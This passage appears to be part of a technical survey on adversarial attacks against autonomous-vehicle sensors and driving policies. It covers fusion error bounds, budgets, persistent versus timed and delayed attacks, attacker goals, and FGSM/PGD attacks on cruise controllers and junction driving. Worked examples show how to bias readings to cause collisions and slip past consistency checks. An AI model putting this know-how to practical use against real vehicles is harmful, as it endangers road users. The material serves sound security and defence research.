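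A car that fails the 2s condition can sometimes still narrow down its state. Tan, Ong and colleagues show in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) that a system that is only s-sparse observable has a finite list of possible states. In the four-reading example, the list is 30 and 27 m/s, and the car can choose an action that is safe at both speeds. Below s-sparse observability, the list can be infinite. Niazi, Chong and colleagues present a method in *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (2023) that computes a region containing the true state even if the attacker controls all but one sensor, as long as the genuine sensors are enough for observability.

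### What noise changes

Mishra and colleagues illustrate the effect of noise with three sensors that measure the same quantity, one of which gives false readings. Without noise, the two genuine sensors agree exactly, so the false one can be identified. Noise makes all three readings differ even when no sensor is compromised, so a small falsification looks like ordinary measurement error.

Their method looks for a group of sensors that agree well enough over a long period. If the attacker controls at most k of p sensors, the method tries groups of p − k, runs a Kalman filter on each, and checks whether the residuals (the gaps between the readings and the filter's predictions) are about as large as noise alone would make them. A group that passes may still include a compromised sensor, but only one whose errors do little damage.

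This method cannot recover the exact state, but its long-run average error comes arbitrarily close to the smallest that any method can guarantee. An attacker could set the readings of k sensors to zero, and the car would have to rely on the rest. No method can therefore guarantee a smaller error than a Kalman filter gets from the least informative group of p − k genuine sensors.

Yang and Lv prove a simpler bound for N readings of one quantity, of which at most q are false, with q below N/2. Their algorithm averages every group of N − q readings and picks the group whose readings lie closest to their average. If noise moves each genuine reading by at most m, the readings in an entirely genuine group lie within 2m of their average. At least one such group exists, so the readings in the chosen group also lie within 2m of their average. The chosen group contains at least one genuine reading,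 which is within m of the true value, so its average is at most 3m from the true value. With five speed sensors and noise of up to 0.2 m/s, two false sensors can cause an error of at most 0.6 m/s, however extreme their readings are.

*A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) uses the same kind of selection among redundant sensors and also requires N − 2q to be at least 1. *Attack-Resilient H2, H-infinity, and L1 State Estimator* (2018) defines resilience by this more modest goal, so the worst error must be finite but need not be zero.

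The limit of half the sensors still applies when measurements are noisy. *Towards a Unified Resilience Analysis* (2016) cites a result by Mo and Sinopoli for estimating a single quantity. If fewer than half the sensors are secure, the estimator should ignore all of them. An attacker who controls a majority, with no limit on the size of the false readings, can shift an estimate based on them by any amount, so a guess made before seeing the readings has a smaller worst-case error.

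### A size limit on every sensor

An attack on every sensor is worth analysing only if there is a limit, called a perturbation budget, on how far the attacker can shift the readings. The vehicle still cannot determine the true state exactly, but that state must lie within a known distance of the readings.

The model by Xiang and colleagues shows how much this matters. Their car may accelerate towards an obstacle only if it could still stop after one more control interval:

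2Bd > v² + (A + B)(Aε² + 2vε)

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, A the acceleration, B the braking rate and ε the control interval. If A = 2 m/s², B = 5 m/s² and ε = 0.1 seconds, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 40 metres to brake to a stop, and the rule lets it accelerate only if the obstacle is more than 42.8 metres away.

An attacker without a size limit can report a distance of 500 metres and make the car accelerate from any position, so no safety margin would be large enough. An attacker with a 10% limit can make the distance read 10% too long and the speed 10% too low, so the car accepts any true distance above 31.8 metres. This is still fatal, because the car needs 40 metres to stop. But a designer who knows the limit can divide the measured distance by 1.1 and the measured speed by 0.9 before applying the rule, which makes the car safe against every attack within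 the limit. With this correction, the car needs 57.8 metres instead of 42.8 before it will accelerate when nobody is attacking.

A similar bound applies when a car combines several readings of the same quantity. Suppose it estimates a speed as a weighted average of readings zₖ, with weights wₖ that are not negative and add up to 1. If the attacker can change reading k by at most tₖ, the earlier formula for linear outputs gives a largest error of

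Σ wₖtₖ

This sum is a weighted average of the limits, so it cannot be less than the smallest tₖ. With limits of 1, 2, 3 and 4 m/s, equal weights allow an error of 2.5 m/s. The best weighting puts all the weight on the sensor with the 1 m/s limit, which reduces the allowed error to 1 m/s.

A different weighting is best against an attacker who can falsify only one sensor of their choice. The largest error is then the largest single wₖtₖ, and the car minimizes it by making these products equal, with each weight inversely proportional to that sensor's limit tₖ.

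| Weights on the four sensors | Worst error, one sensor falsified | Worst error, all four falsified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 m/s | 2.5 m/s |
| 0.48, 0.24, 0.16, 0.12 | 0.48 m/s | 1.92 m/s |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |

Spreading the weight across sensors protects against an attack on one of them, but concentrating it is better protection when all of them are attacked. A designer who assumes the wrong attacker can roughly double the worst error. Concentrating the weight also averages out less noise, so the car could measure speed less accurately when there is no attack.

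Better fusion does not lower the worst-case error either. Suppose all four sensors report 31 m/s. The true speed could be 30 m/s, with every reading 1 m/s too high, or 32 m/s, with every reading 1 m/s too low. Any estimate is wrong by at least 1 m/s in one of these cases. Better fusion does help against a careless attacker. If the sensor with the 1 m/s limit reads 31 m/s and the one with the 2 m/s limit reads 28 m/s, the true speed must be at least 30 m/s by the first reading and at most 30 m/s by the second, so it is exactly 30 m/s. The car can make this deduction only if it knows the attacker's limits and noise is negligible.

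Under a uniform percentage budget, redundant sensors do not reduce the worst-case error. If every speed sensor can be wrong by 10%, then at 30 m/s every tₖ is 3 m/s, and the worst error is 3 m/s for any weighting, whether the vehicle has one speed sensor or forty.

These bounds hold only if the limit applies to the difference between the false reading and the true one. Some threat models instead limit the residual, which is the difference between the reading and the filter's current estimate. For example, a position filter for a parked car might move its estimate a fifth of the way towards each new reading, ten times a second. If false readings must stay within 0.5 metres of the true position, an estimate that starts out correct never moves more than 0.5 metres away. If they must only stay within 0.5 metres of the current estimate, the attacker can keep reporting a position 0.5 metres ahead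 of it. The estimate then moves 0.1 metres with each reading and is 60 metres off after a minute.

*Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version for an attacker who controls all the sensors of a linear system. If the attacker is limited only by a bound on the residual, the estimation error is guaranteed to stay bounded only if the system is stable by itself, meaning disturbances die away without any control. A car's position does not meet this condition, since nothing pulls a displaced car back to where it was.

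### An early experiment with four speed sources

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Security and Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Ferdowsi, Challita and colleagues, 2018) compares an attack on one source of speed readings with an attack on all of them. In its simulation, one car follows another and adjusts its speed towards its estimate of the leader's speed. This estimate is a weighted average of readings from four sources: a camera, a radar, a radio beacon from the leader and a roadside sensor. The attacker can shift the four readings by at most 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.5 m/s, with a limit of 1 m/s for the beacon. By the formula above, equal weights allow an error of up to 1 m/s, and the best weighting allows up to 0.5 m/s.

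The car and the attacker learned by playing against each other. At each step, the car chose the weights and the attacker chose the false data. Each used a neural network with a memory of its own past actions and of the gap's past deviations from its ideal value. The attacker's reward was the square of the deviation, and the car's was the negative of that square.

When the attacker could falsify only the beacon, the car learned to rely more on the other sources, even though the beacon was the least noisy of the four. Regret, the paper's term for the square of the deviation, rose at first but fell to zero by the end of the 100-second run. When the attacker could falsify all four sources, the car had no safe source and kept briefly shifting weight from one to another, while the attacker held the false data close to the limits. Regret rose sharply in the first ten seconds and then stayed almost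 constant, with the gap about 10 metres from its ideal value.

Ferdowsi and colleagues also tested a car with fixed Kalman filter weights, based on the known noise level of each source. Its gap also settled, but at a larger deviation than the trained car's. The weighted-average bound would suggest this result, because weights based on noise don't reflect how far an attacker can shift each source's reading.

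The worst case in this model is larger than 10 metres. The following car matches the leader's speed but does not correct the gap. If the attacker held all four biases at their upper limits, any weighting without negative weights would overestimate the leader's speed by at least 0.5 m/s. The follower would settle at least 0.5 m/s too fast and close nearly 50 metres in 100 seconds. The trained attacker evidently did not find this strategy, or the trained car prevented it from working.

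Ferdowsi and colleagues suggest that the car could correct the remaining deviation by feeding it back into the car-following rule, which requires a trustworthy measurement of the gap. Their "all-sensor" attacker falsifies every source of the leader's speed but leaves the follower's own speed and the gap alone, so the experiment does not test an attack on every sensor on the car.

### The cruise controller with every reading biased

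Tiwari's cruise controller does correct the gap, so we can use it to see what happens when the gap reading is also false. In this example, the attacker biases three readings by the same fraction e, each in the direction that brings the cars closer together. The follower's own speed reads low, at v(1 − e), the leader's speed reads high, at v_lead(1 + e), and the gap reads long, at gap × (1 + e). This assumes that the car measures the two speeds separately, for instance with a wheel sensor for its own and a radio message for the leader's.

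In steady driving at speed v, the controller's formula becomes

0 = −3[v(1 − e) − v(1 + e)] + gap × (1 + e) − v(1 − e) − 10

The bracket equals −2ev, so the false difference in speed contributes 6ev. The own-speed error adds another ev through the desired gap. Solving for the gap gives

gap = (10 + v(1 − 7e)) / (1 + e)

The table gives the steady gap for a bias of 10%.

| Biased readings | 10 m/s | 20 m/s | 30 m/s |
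|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 m | 30 m | 40 m |
| Gap only | 18.2 m | 27.3 m | 36.4 m |
| Leader's speed only | 17 m | 24 m | 31 m |
| Own speed only | 16 m | 22 m | 28 m |
| All three | 11.8 m | 14.5 m | 17.3 m |

At 30 m/s, the combined attack reduces the time gap between the cars from 1.33 seconds to 0.58. It shortens the gap by 22.7 metres, slightly less than the 24.6 metres that the three separate attacks remove in total. The combined effect is smaller because the gap bias is a percentage, so it removes less from a gap that the speed biases have already shortened.

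The steady gap at 30 m/s reaches zero when e = 4/21, or about 19%. To get the same result with one sensor, the attacker would need a bias of 33% on the car's own speed or 44% on the leader's. Biasing the gap sensor alone would never be enough, because 40/(1 + e) is always positive. As before, a smaller bias could cause a collision if the leader brakes.

The controller also reads the follower's acceleration, but biasing that reading by a percentage does not change the steady gap, because the true acceleration is zero. An absolute budget would let the attacker use this sensor too, and each 0.1 m/s² subtracted from its reading would shorten the gap by 0.3 metres.

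The directions of the biases matter as much as their sizes. If all three readings are 10% too high, the errors in the two speeds cancel when the controller compares them, and the steady gap at 30 m/s is 39.1 metres, less than a metre below normal. An experiment that multiplied every reading by 1.1 would make this controller look almost immune to an all-sensor attack with a 10% budget.

But a simple check that compares the measured speeds with the measured gap would expose the more harmful combination. At 30 m/s, the false speeds make the leader seem to be pulling away at 6 m/s, yet the measured gap stays at 19 metres. To pass this check in steady driving, the attacker has to give both speeds the same bias. Within the 10% budget, the most harmful way to do that is to make both speeds read low and the gap read long, which leaves a real gap of 37/1.1, or 33.6 metres. A car whose radar measures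 relative speed directly would keep the same gap.

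## The duration: persistent, intermittent and precisely timed attacks

The 17-metre gap calculated above, for a car travelling at 30 m/s with three biased readings, appears only if the attacker maintains the biases until the car settles. If the attack stops after a second, the car starts to close in and then returns to its normal distance. A threat model therefore has to specify when the attacker can interfere, as well as with which sensors and by how much.

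### Schedules and attack counts

Let xₜ be 1 at the time steps when the attacker falsifies a reading and 0 at all others. The car then receives

ỹₜ = yₜ + xₜδₜ

Once a persistent attack has begun, xₜ stays at 1, while in an intermittent attack it switches between 1 and 0. A timed attack is an intermittent one in which the attacker picks the moments according to what the car is doing, for instance by waiting until it is about to cross a lane of traffic. An attack-count budget Γ limits how often the attacker may interfere:

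Σ xₜ ≤ Γ

*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) limits the number of steps at which an attacker can perturb the input to networks that play Atari games. Fan and colleagues limit the size of the perturbation at each step but not the number of steps.

The number of attacked steps shows how long an attack lasts only if the length of a step is known. Five steps last half a second if the car takes ten readings a second, and five seconds if it takes one. The share of the drive under attack also matters. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* allows 5 attacks in a drive of at most 30 steps, so most steps are not attacked unless the drive ends early.

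### What a held bias does to the cruise controller

Suppose the leader drives at constant speed and the attacker adds an offset c(t) to the follower's speed reading. If e is the difference between the gap and its normal value, the controller's formula gives

e‴ + 3e″ + 4e′ + e = 4c(t)

where each prime stands for one rate of change over time. If the attacker holds c constant, the rates of change die away and leave e = 4c, the shift found earlier. If the attacker stops, the right-hand side becomes zero and e decays to zero as well. Holding a bias moves the car to a new resting point, while a short bias only disturbs it.

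The slowest part of the response shrinks to 37% of its size in about 3.1 seconds, its time constant. The table shows how much of the gap an offset of −2.5 m/s removes when it begins during steady driving.

| How long the attacker holds the offset | Largest loss of gap |
|---|---|
| 1 s | 2.2 m |
| 2 s | 4.1 m |
| 5 s | 7.6 m |
| 10 s | 9.5 m |
| Until the car settles | 10 m |

After a one-second attack, the gap keeps shrinking for another 1.3 seconds because the car has already picked up speed. Ten seconds after the attack ends, the gap is only about 15 centimetres short.

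Switching the same offset on and off quickly weakens the attack, because the car responds too slowly to follow each change and reacts to the average instead. If the attacker applies −2.5 m/s for half of every second, the gap settles about 5 metres short instead of 10. Doubling the offset would restore the full effect, but a limit on its size may prevent this.

Timing matters when an attack must be short. A single false speed reading has its largest effect on the gap about 1.8 seconds later, so a one-second attack does the most harm if it begins about 2.3 seconds before the gap would otherwise be smallest. But no schedule does more harm than holding the offset at its negative limit throughout, because in this controller a low speed reading shortens the gap at every later moment. The equations are linear, so this is true however the leader drives. It is not guaranteed for a trained driving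 network, because the same false reading may make the network brake in one situation and accelerate in another.

### Tiwari's search for collisions

Tiwari's experiments with this controller vary the size of the offset and when the attack begins. The starting conditions covered by the model checker can include the controller taking over at 30 m/s with a gap of only 10 metres while the follower is still accelerating at 2 m/s².

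In the result given earlier, the attack begins as soon as the controller takes over. Offsets of up to 2.1 m/s caused no collision, but an offset of 2.2 m/s caused one within six seconds. Larger offsets, up to 6.5 m/s, shortened the time to a collision only gradually. Tiwari suggests that a monitor could almost guarantee safety by discarding speed readings off by more than 2.1 m/s, although it would need another way to determine the true speed.

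In the next set of runs, the attacker waited before starting the attack. A two-second delay raised the offset needed to cause a collision in under six seconds from 2.2 to more than 2.6 m/s, and longer delays made the attack harder still, because the controller had time to correct the initial error. The controller's slowest time constant is 3.1 seconds, so two seconds without interference removes nearly half of the slowest-decaying part of that error.

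Tiwari then let the attacker use the waiting time for a milder attack, small enough to pass for noise, before switching to the full one. A preliminary offset of up to 1 m/s hardly helped. The full attack took about as long as it did without the mild phase, or slightly less. Lengthening the mild phase only gave the controller more time to recover.

A preliminary offset of up to 2 m/s did help the attacker. For most of the full-strength offsets tested, extending the preliminary phase from two seconds to four shortened the time the full attack needed. Beyond four seconds, the advantage shrank. An offset of 2 m/s is also close to the 2.1 m/s at which the car was still safe, so this attacker used nearly dangerous offsets from the start and was therefore easier to notice.

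These thresholds fit the steady-state calculation, in which an offset of −2.5 m/s reduces the gap to zero when the cars stop. For offsets between 2.2 and 2.5 m/s in magnitude, the steady gap stays positive at every speed, so a collision can happen only while the car is still reacting to bad starting conditions or to the leader's driving. Above 2.5 m/s, the attacker can hold the offset and wait for traffic to stop. All the full-strength offsets in the delayed attacks are above this threshold, at 2.53 to 2.8 m/s.

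The finding of safety at 2.1 m/s is less certain, because the search checked for collisions only every two seconds and could miss one in between. The equations allow one car to pass through the other, and the code counted a negative gap as unsafe only if the follower was faster than the leader. This condition makes no difference under continuous observation, because the gap can close only while the follower is faster. With checks two seconds apart, the follower may no longer be faster by the next check, and the collision goes unrecorded. The search also simplified the take-over rule in a way that left out some permitted starting conditions. The true threshold could therefore be somewhat below 2.1 m/s.

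### The case for a few well-timed attacks

An attacker has plenty of time when a car is following another at a steady distance, but not when it is crossing a junction. Most research on timed attacks concerns situations where a single bad decision has serious consequences.

Lin and colleagues use the video game Pong to explain why timing matters. A falsified image does nothing while the ball is far from the player's paddle, but it can make the player miss when the ball is close. A run of L steps has 2^L possible attack schedules, too many to search. Their attacker instead strikes when the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities that the network assigns to actions exceeds a threshold, because a large gap suggests that the choice of action matters. Across five Atari games, this attack reduced the score as much as attacking at every step did, while interfering about a quarter as often.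 They also argue that fewer attacks are harder to detect.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes several other timing rules from later work. One is to attack when the network's estimate of its future reward is high. Another is to predict the coming states and choose the attack that would do the most damage.

*Less is More* applied learned attack timing to driving. Its attacker is a neural network that observes the traffic, the action the car is about to take and the number of attacks left. At each step, the network decides whether to attack and sets a target acceleration for the car, and a separate method computes a small perturbation to make the car choose that acceleration. The attacker receives a reward only for a collision. During training, a run ends once the attacks are used up, so that the network doesn't learn from long stretches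 in which it cannot attack.

The simulated car must turn left across traffic at a junction without lights. The table gives the share of 100 test drives that ended in a collision, with the average number of attacks per drive in brackets. The attacks use projected gradient descent (PGD), which refines each perturbation in many small steps. Three of the four driving policies were trained with standard algorithms, and the fourth with FNI-RL, a method designed for safer driving.

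| Driving policy | No attack | Timed attack | Attack at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 96% (2.7) | 95% (18.4) |
| SAC | 0% | 98% (3.4) | 79% (22.8) |
| TD3 | 20% | 90% (2.1) | 99% (17.8) |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 89% (3.0) | 97% (17.1) |

Attacking at two or three well-chosen moments was nearly always enough. But attacking at every step caused more collisions in six of eight comparisons, including those for all four policies when the perturbations were computed with a simpler method. The paper's headline gain of at least 130% is in "attack efficiency", defined as the collision rate multiplied by e^(−0.05 × number of attacks). This measure cuts the score of an attacker who strikes 20 times by 63%, so a timed attack can score higher while causing fewer collisions.

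The comparison also included an attacker who could directly replace the car's chosen acceleration. Against the PPO policy, this attacker caused a collision in every test drive, with an average of 1.6 interventions. So one or two wrong accelerations are usually enough to cause a collision at this junction, whereas the cruise controller has to receive false readings for several seconds before most of the gap is gone.

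More attacks can still help in some situations. Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, trained a network to imitate successful timed attacks and tested it with different budgets. With the size limit ε at 0.05, raising the number of attacks from 4 to 7 increased the collision rate from 51% to 67% at a left turn, and from 16% to 53% for a car merging from a slip road. Doubling ε to 0.1 helped at the left turn, but in the merging task with 4 attacks, the collision rate fell from 16% to 8%. A larger ε cannot weaken the best possible attacker, because all the smaller perturbations are still available. The drop therefore shows that the network was far from the best possible attacker, so its collision rates do not measure how safe the car is at each budget.

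The same paper notes that a tight limit on the number of attacks makes an attacker harder to train, because a network that can rarely act has few chances to learn what works. Attackers trained from scratch against one of the policies averaged a 39% collision rate at the left turn, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across training runs.

Attackers may also need a pause between false readings. In a radar experiment in *Who is in Control?* (2020), the attackers first made the vehicle detect a slow obstacle ahead, at distances shrinking from 40 to 22.5 metres, and it slowed down. They then stopped spoofing so that the vehicle would regain speed, which it did because the road seemed clear. Next, they shifted the apparent position of a real stationary obstacle by 6°, which at 40 metres places it about 4 metres to the side, outside the vehicle's lane. The vehicle kept its speed and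 would have hit the obstacle.

### Delayed readings: the Split Temporal Adversary

The timed attacks on driving networks described so far alter the content of a reading. The Split Temporal Adversary in *STA* (Xiong and Chang, 2026) instead delays the reading without changing it. The attack replaces the car's current camera image, or its current speed and route data, with the version from ten steps earlier. The old reading was correct when the sensor took it, so it looks normal on its own, but it causes trouble when combined with current data from the other source.

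In the notation used here, a delay of n steps is the perturbation

δₜ = yₜ₋ₙ − yₜ

The error from a delayed reading depends on how much the scene has changed. If a car is approaching a stationary vehicle at 10 m/s, a distance reading that is one second old is 10 metres too long. At a true distance of 30 metres, that is an error of 33%, far beyond a 10% budget. In unchanging conditions, the old and new readings are the same, so the attack has no effect. Even a delay attack that never ended would leave the cruise controller's steady gap unchanged, although it could make the car respond more slowly or oscillate.

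At each step, the attacker decides whether to attack and, separately, which of the two inputs to delay. It observes the same data as the car, the action the car would take without interference, and its own remaining attack budget, but it does not see inside the driving network. Training updates the choice of input only at steps where an attack took place, because at other steps that choice had no effect. The attacker earns the reward if a collision occurs within a set time after an attack.

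Xiong and Chang tested the method in dense traffic in the CARLA driving simulator, with 50 drives for each of five random seeds. They compared it with random delays to one input, random delays to both, and a learned attacker that chooses when to add PGD perturbations. They attacked policies trained with PPO and SAC, a policy called DARRL trained to resist altered readings, and a policy built on a vision-language model, which interprets images together with written instructions. The table gives the collision rates.

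| Attack | PPO | SAC | DARRL | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2% |
| Random delay, one input | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Random delay, both inputs | 12.0% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 2% |
| Learned timing, PGD perturbations | 16.8% | 16.8% | 32.2% | 2% |
| Split Temporal Adversary | 35.6% | 18.2% | 18.6% | 62% |

Learned delays clearly beat random ones, even when the random delays hit both inputs at once, so for this attacker choosing the moment and the input mattered more than affecting both. The comparison with altered readings is less consistent. The Split Temporal Adversary did far better against PPO and the vision-language model, slightly better against SAC, and much worse against DARRL. The SAC margin is too small to mean much over 250 drives. Xiong and Chang conclude that resistance to altered readings does not imply resistance to late ones.

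This attack is not very sparse. The attacker had a budget of 30 attacks in a drive of at most 50 steps and used 24 to 27 of them on average. All the baselines had the same budget and nearly exhausted it, so the experiment shows that learned timing beats random timing when the number of attacks is similar. It did not test a delay at every step, so it does not show whether a persistent delay would have caused more or fewer collisions.

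### Which assumption makes the stronger attacker

An attacker who can interfere at every step can also choose to interfere at only some of them. With the same size limit, sensors and knowledge, the best persistent attacker therefore does at least as much damage as the best sparse one. Testing a vehicle only against one-second attacks does not show that it can withstand a ten-second attack.

This argument applies to the best possible attack, but experiments use whatever attack the researchers found. The persistent attack in *Less is More* had to interfere at every step. It caused collisions in 79% of drives against the SAC policy, compared with 98% for the timed attack. A persistent attacker free to choose zero interference at some steps could have copied the timed attack exactly. A likely reason for the gap is that early interference changes when the car reaches the junction, which spoils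 a later opportunity to cause a collision. A low collision rate under a fixed persistent attack is therefore weak evidence that the car is safe.

Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025) met a similar problem in *D4+*. Their attacker falsifies no sensors but drives the car at the front of a line of vehicles using adaptive cruise control, and tries to make the cars behind crash into each other without hitting the attacker's car. In earlier work, the team restricted this driver to fixed patterns such as stop-and-go. When they let the search choose the throttle or brake at every instant, it found harmful manoeuvres that the fixed patterns had excluded.

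*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* defends the sparse assumption on different grounds. It treats continuous attacks as unrealistic, and it argues that a car trained under constant interference sees too little normal driving to learn it properly. The second point is about training, and it can be true even if persistent attacks are possible.

Whether a persistent attack is possible depends partly on the attacker's equipment. Zhang and colleagues rate attacks by "continuity", from an error in a single frame of sensor data to a reliable error in every frame. An attack must succeed in at least 90% of frames to get the top rating. Some goals need that reliability. Making a radar misplace an object, for example, takes an unbroken sequence of false signals. The car's own software can also make an intermittent attack persistent. Object tracking is meant to keep following a vehicle when the detector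 briefly misses it, so it can turn scattered false detections into one continuous false object before they reach the driving policy.

A persistent attack also gives a monitor more evidence, because errors too small to notice in one reading can add up over many. Interfering at every step can therefore make detection more likely, and an attacker who must avoid detection but cannot vary the perturbation may do better by striking less often.

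An attacker who targets every sensor also benefits from persistence, because no genuine reading arrives to expose the false ones. Jovanov and Pajic (2017), in *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, calculated what happens if the car can occasionally guarantee itself a genuine reading. Their attacker can alter messages on the vehicle's internal network by any amount that keeps the residuals small enough to avoid raising the alarm rate noticeably. The defence adds a cryptographic code that the attacker cannot forge, but only to some messages, because protecting all of them would take too much network capacity.

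In one example, a vehicle tracks its position and speed 100 times a second, and the acceptable errors are up to 0.5 metres and 0.5 m/s. With no protected messages, an attacker targeting all sensors could exceed the limit in four steps, or 0.04 seconds. With one protected step in every 20 or 30, the error stayed within the limit indefinitely, even though the attacker knew the schedule. With one in every 35, the attacker could exceed the limit. The attacker can push the car's estimate away from the truth between protected steps, but must keep the error small enough that the next genuine reading doesn't reveal the attack.

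Jovanov and Pajic prove a general version for linear systems. A stealthy attacker cannot make the expected estimation error grow without limit, whichever sensors are compromised, if all sensors deliver genuine data for a few consecutive steps at intervals no longer than some fixed length. In the example, one step of genuine data each time is enough because the sensors measure position and speed directly. *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication* (2020) extends the approach to schedules that protect different sensors at different times, so the network doesn't have to carry all the extra authentication codes at once.

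These guarantees depend on where the attacker interferes. A cryptographic code shows that nobody changed a message after the sensor sent it. If the attacker deceives the sensor itself, for instance with a false satellite signal, the car receives a correctly authenticated message containing a false position, and the attack continues even during every protected step.

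## The attacker's goal and how a worst-case attack is computed

At 30 m/s, an attacker who makes the cruise controller read its own car's speed as 10% too low shortens the following distance from 40 metres to 28. Making the same reading 10% too high lengthens the distance to 52 metres. Both attacks use the same sensor, budget and schedule, but only the first brings the car closer to a collision. The budget, sensors and duration limit which false readings the attacker can produce, and the attacker's goal determines which of those is worst.

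### Goals as states to reach

Most goals in the literature amount to getting the car into some set of states. Write xₜ for the state of the car and the surrounding traffic at time t, U for the set the attacker wants to reach, and T for the time available. The attacker's objective is then to maximise

P(xₜ ∈ U for some t ≤ T)

A reward of 1 the first time the car enters U, and 0 otherwise, gives the same objective, because the expected reward equals this probability. Fan and colleagues use a collision reward of this form.

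| Goal | States in U |
|---|---|
| Collision | The gap to another road user is zero |
| Leaving the lane or road | The car is more than a set distance from the centre of its lane |
| Needless hard braking | The car brakes hard with nothing in its way |
| Immobilising the car | The car has stood still for a set time without a reason |
| Diversion | The car is within a few metres of a place the attacker chose |

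In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) derive distances for the second goal from the usual widths of cars, lanes and road shoulders. On a local road, a car leaves the road once it is 0.895 metres off its line and enters the oncoming lane at 2.405 metres. On a motorway, the distances are 1.945 and 2.855 metres.

Needless braking is dangerous mainly because of the traffic behind, so the state has to include the following vehicle. Otherwise an attack that causes a pile-up gets the same score as one that only jolts the passengers. An attacker who wants to immobilise the car benefits from a common safety measure, which is to stop whenever the sensor data seems unreliable.

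Diversion has received less attention than the other goals. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Abdo and colleagues, 2026) simulates an attacker who leads a car to the wrong destination while the car still obeys traffic rules. The attacker drives ahead of the victim and uses a rear-mounted screen to show patterns that bias a camera-based driving network towards a particular steering angle. A feedback loop compares the victim's position and heading with the attacker's route to pick the next pattern.

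The team tried 39 diversions on each of two driving networks, and 34 succeeded on each. The steering changed in the intended direction after only 73% of pattern switches on one network and 79% on the other, but the feedback loop could correct the misses. Success fell from 25 of 26 attempts on routes with one junction to 20 of 26 on routes with three. The screen can show any image, so these rates do not indicate what a bounded sensor bias could achieve.

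### Lowering the policy's own reward

Some attackers have no target set and instead try to minimize the reward used to train the driving policy. This is convenient because the reward already exists and gives a score at every step. But a training reward usually combines progress, comfort and safety in one number, so the easiest way to lower it may have little to do with safety.

Suppose a car earns 1 point for each second of driving, nothing while it stands still, and −20 for a collision, which ends the run. A run otherwise lasts 100 seconds. The attacker can, within the budget, either hold the car at its starting point or make it misjudge a junction it reaches after 50 seconds of driving.

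| Outcome | Policy's reward | Attacker's reward if only collisions count |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 0 |
| Car never moves | 0 | 0 |
| Collision at the junction | 50 − 20 = 30 | 1 |

The attacker who wants to lower the policy's reward keeps the car parked, while the one rewarded only for collisions sends it into the junction. They would choose the same attack only if the collision penalty were above 50 points. Training usually discounts later rewards, which raises this threshold because the penalty comes at the end. With a discount factor of 0.99 per second, the threshold is about 65 points.

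The answer would change again if the reward subtracted a point for each second the car stood still. The parked car would then score −100, and without discounting, a collision would be the worse outcome only if its penalty exceeded 150. A large drop in a policy's average reward is therefore poor evidence of danger unless the experiment also counts collisions.

### One-step gradient attacks

The simplest way to find an attack looks only at the current readings. Let L be a measure of how harmful the policy's response is, such as the acceleration it commands when the car should be braking. For small perturbations,

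L(y + δ) ≈ L(y) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

where gᵢ, the gradient, is the rate at which L changes with reading i. If each reading has its own limit bᵢ, the sum is largest when

δᵢ = bᵢ × sign(gᵢ)

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which applies the earlier worst-case rule for linear outputs to a policy that is only approximately linear.

The cruise controller's output u is linear in its readings, so the approximation is exact. At 30 m/s with a gap of 40 metres, a 10% budget allows an error of 3 m/s in each speed and 4 metres in the gap. FGSM lowers the reading of the car's own speed and raises the other two, which increases u by 4 × 3 + 3 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 25 m/s³. The all-sensor example that cut the steady gap to 17 metres shifted the readings in the same directions.

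A neural network's output can change nonlinearly within the attack budget, so one large step may overshoot the most damaging reading. Projected gradient descent (PGD), used in the timed attacks on junction driving, avoids this by taking small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one. It also moves any reading that has passed its limit back to the limit.

An attacker who cannot see inside the network can estimate the gradient by raising and lowering each reading slightly and comparing the responses, which takes two queries per reading. The twenty quantities in Fan and colleagues' simulation would need 40 queries, but the 84-by-84-pixel images in the 2019 experiments by Xiao and colleagues needed 14,112. Xiao's group reduced this to between about 1,200 and 6,100 queries, with a similar effect on the driving, by concentrating on parts of the image where the gradient was large.

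The choice of L matters as much as the search method. Xiao and colleagues criticise an early FGSM attack on trained policies because its malicious goal is unclear. The attack only makes the policy's preferred action less likely, and the action that replaces it may be harmless.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) choose L more carefully in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, first released in 2023. Their target is a cruise controller that uses a neural network to estimate the distance to the car ahead from camera images. Their attack alters the image to increase the predicted distance, with a penalty for large changes to the pixels. They increase the distance because making the network less certain that there is a car ahead does not necessarily make the controller accelerate.

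The attacker uses a simple rule to decide when to attack. The car must be closing in on the one ahead and be less than a safe time behind it, such as 2 or 3 seconds, because accelerating is most dangerous in these conditions.

The experiments ran the open-source driver-assistance software OpenPilot in the CARLA simulator. The car started at 60 mph, 75 metres behind a slower vehicle whose behaviour varied across four scenarios. Each attack strategy was run 1,000 times. With no safety interventions, Zhou and colleagues' method caused a hazard in every run. Random pixel changes succeeded in about 0.7% of runs and an adapted version of PGD in about 53%, based on the reported ratios of 142.9 and 1.9. The timing rule also mattered, as the method caused 28.6 times as many hazards as random attacks.

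Zhou and colleagues then added emergency braking and a simulated driver who noticed anything unusual at once and reacted 2.5 seconds later. They report that their attack still succeeded in 82.6% of runs, while the safeguards stopped all the attacks with random or PGD-based pixel changes. A test without safeguards would have overstated the danger of the PGD-based attack in this setting, making it look about half as dangerous as theirs.

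### Collisions that need preparation

Zhou and colleagues' rule works because a car that is already too close needs only a push in the wrong direction to collide. Other collisions depend on what the attacker did much earlier.

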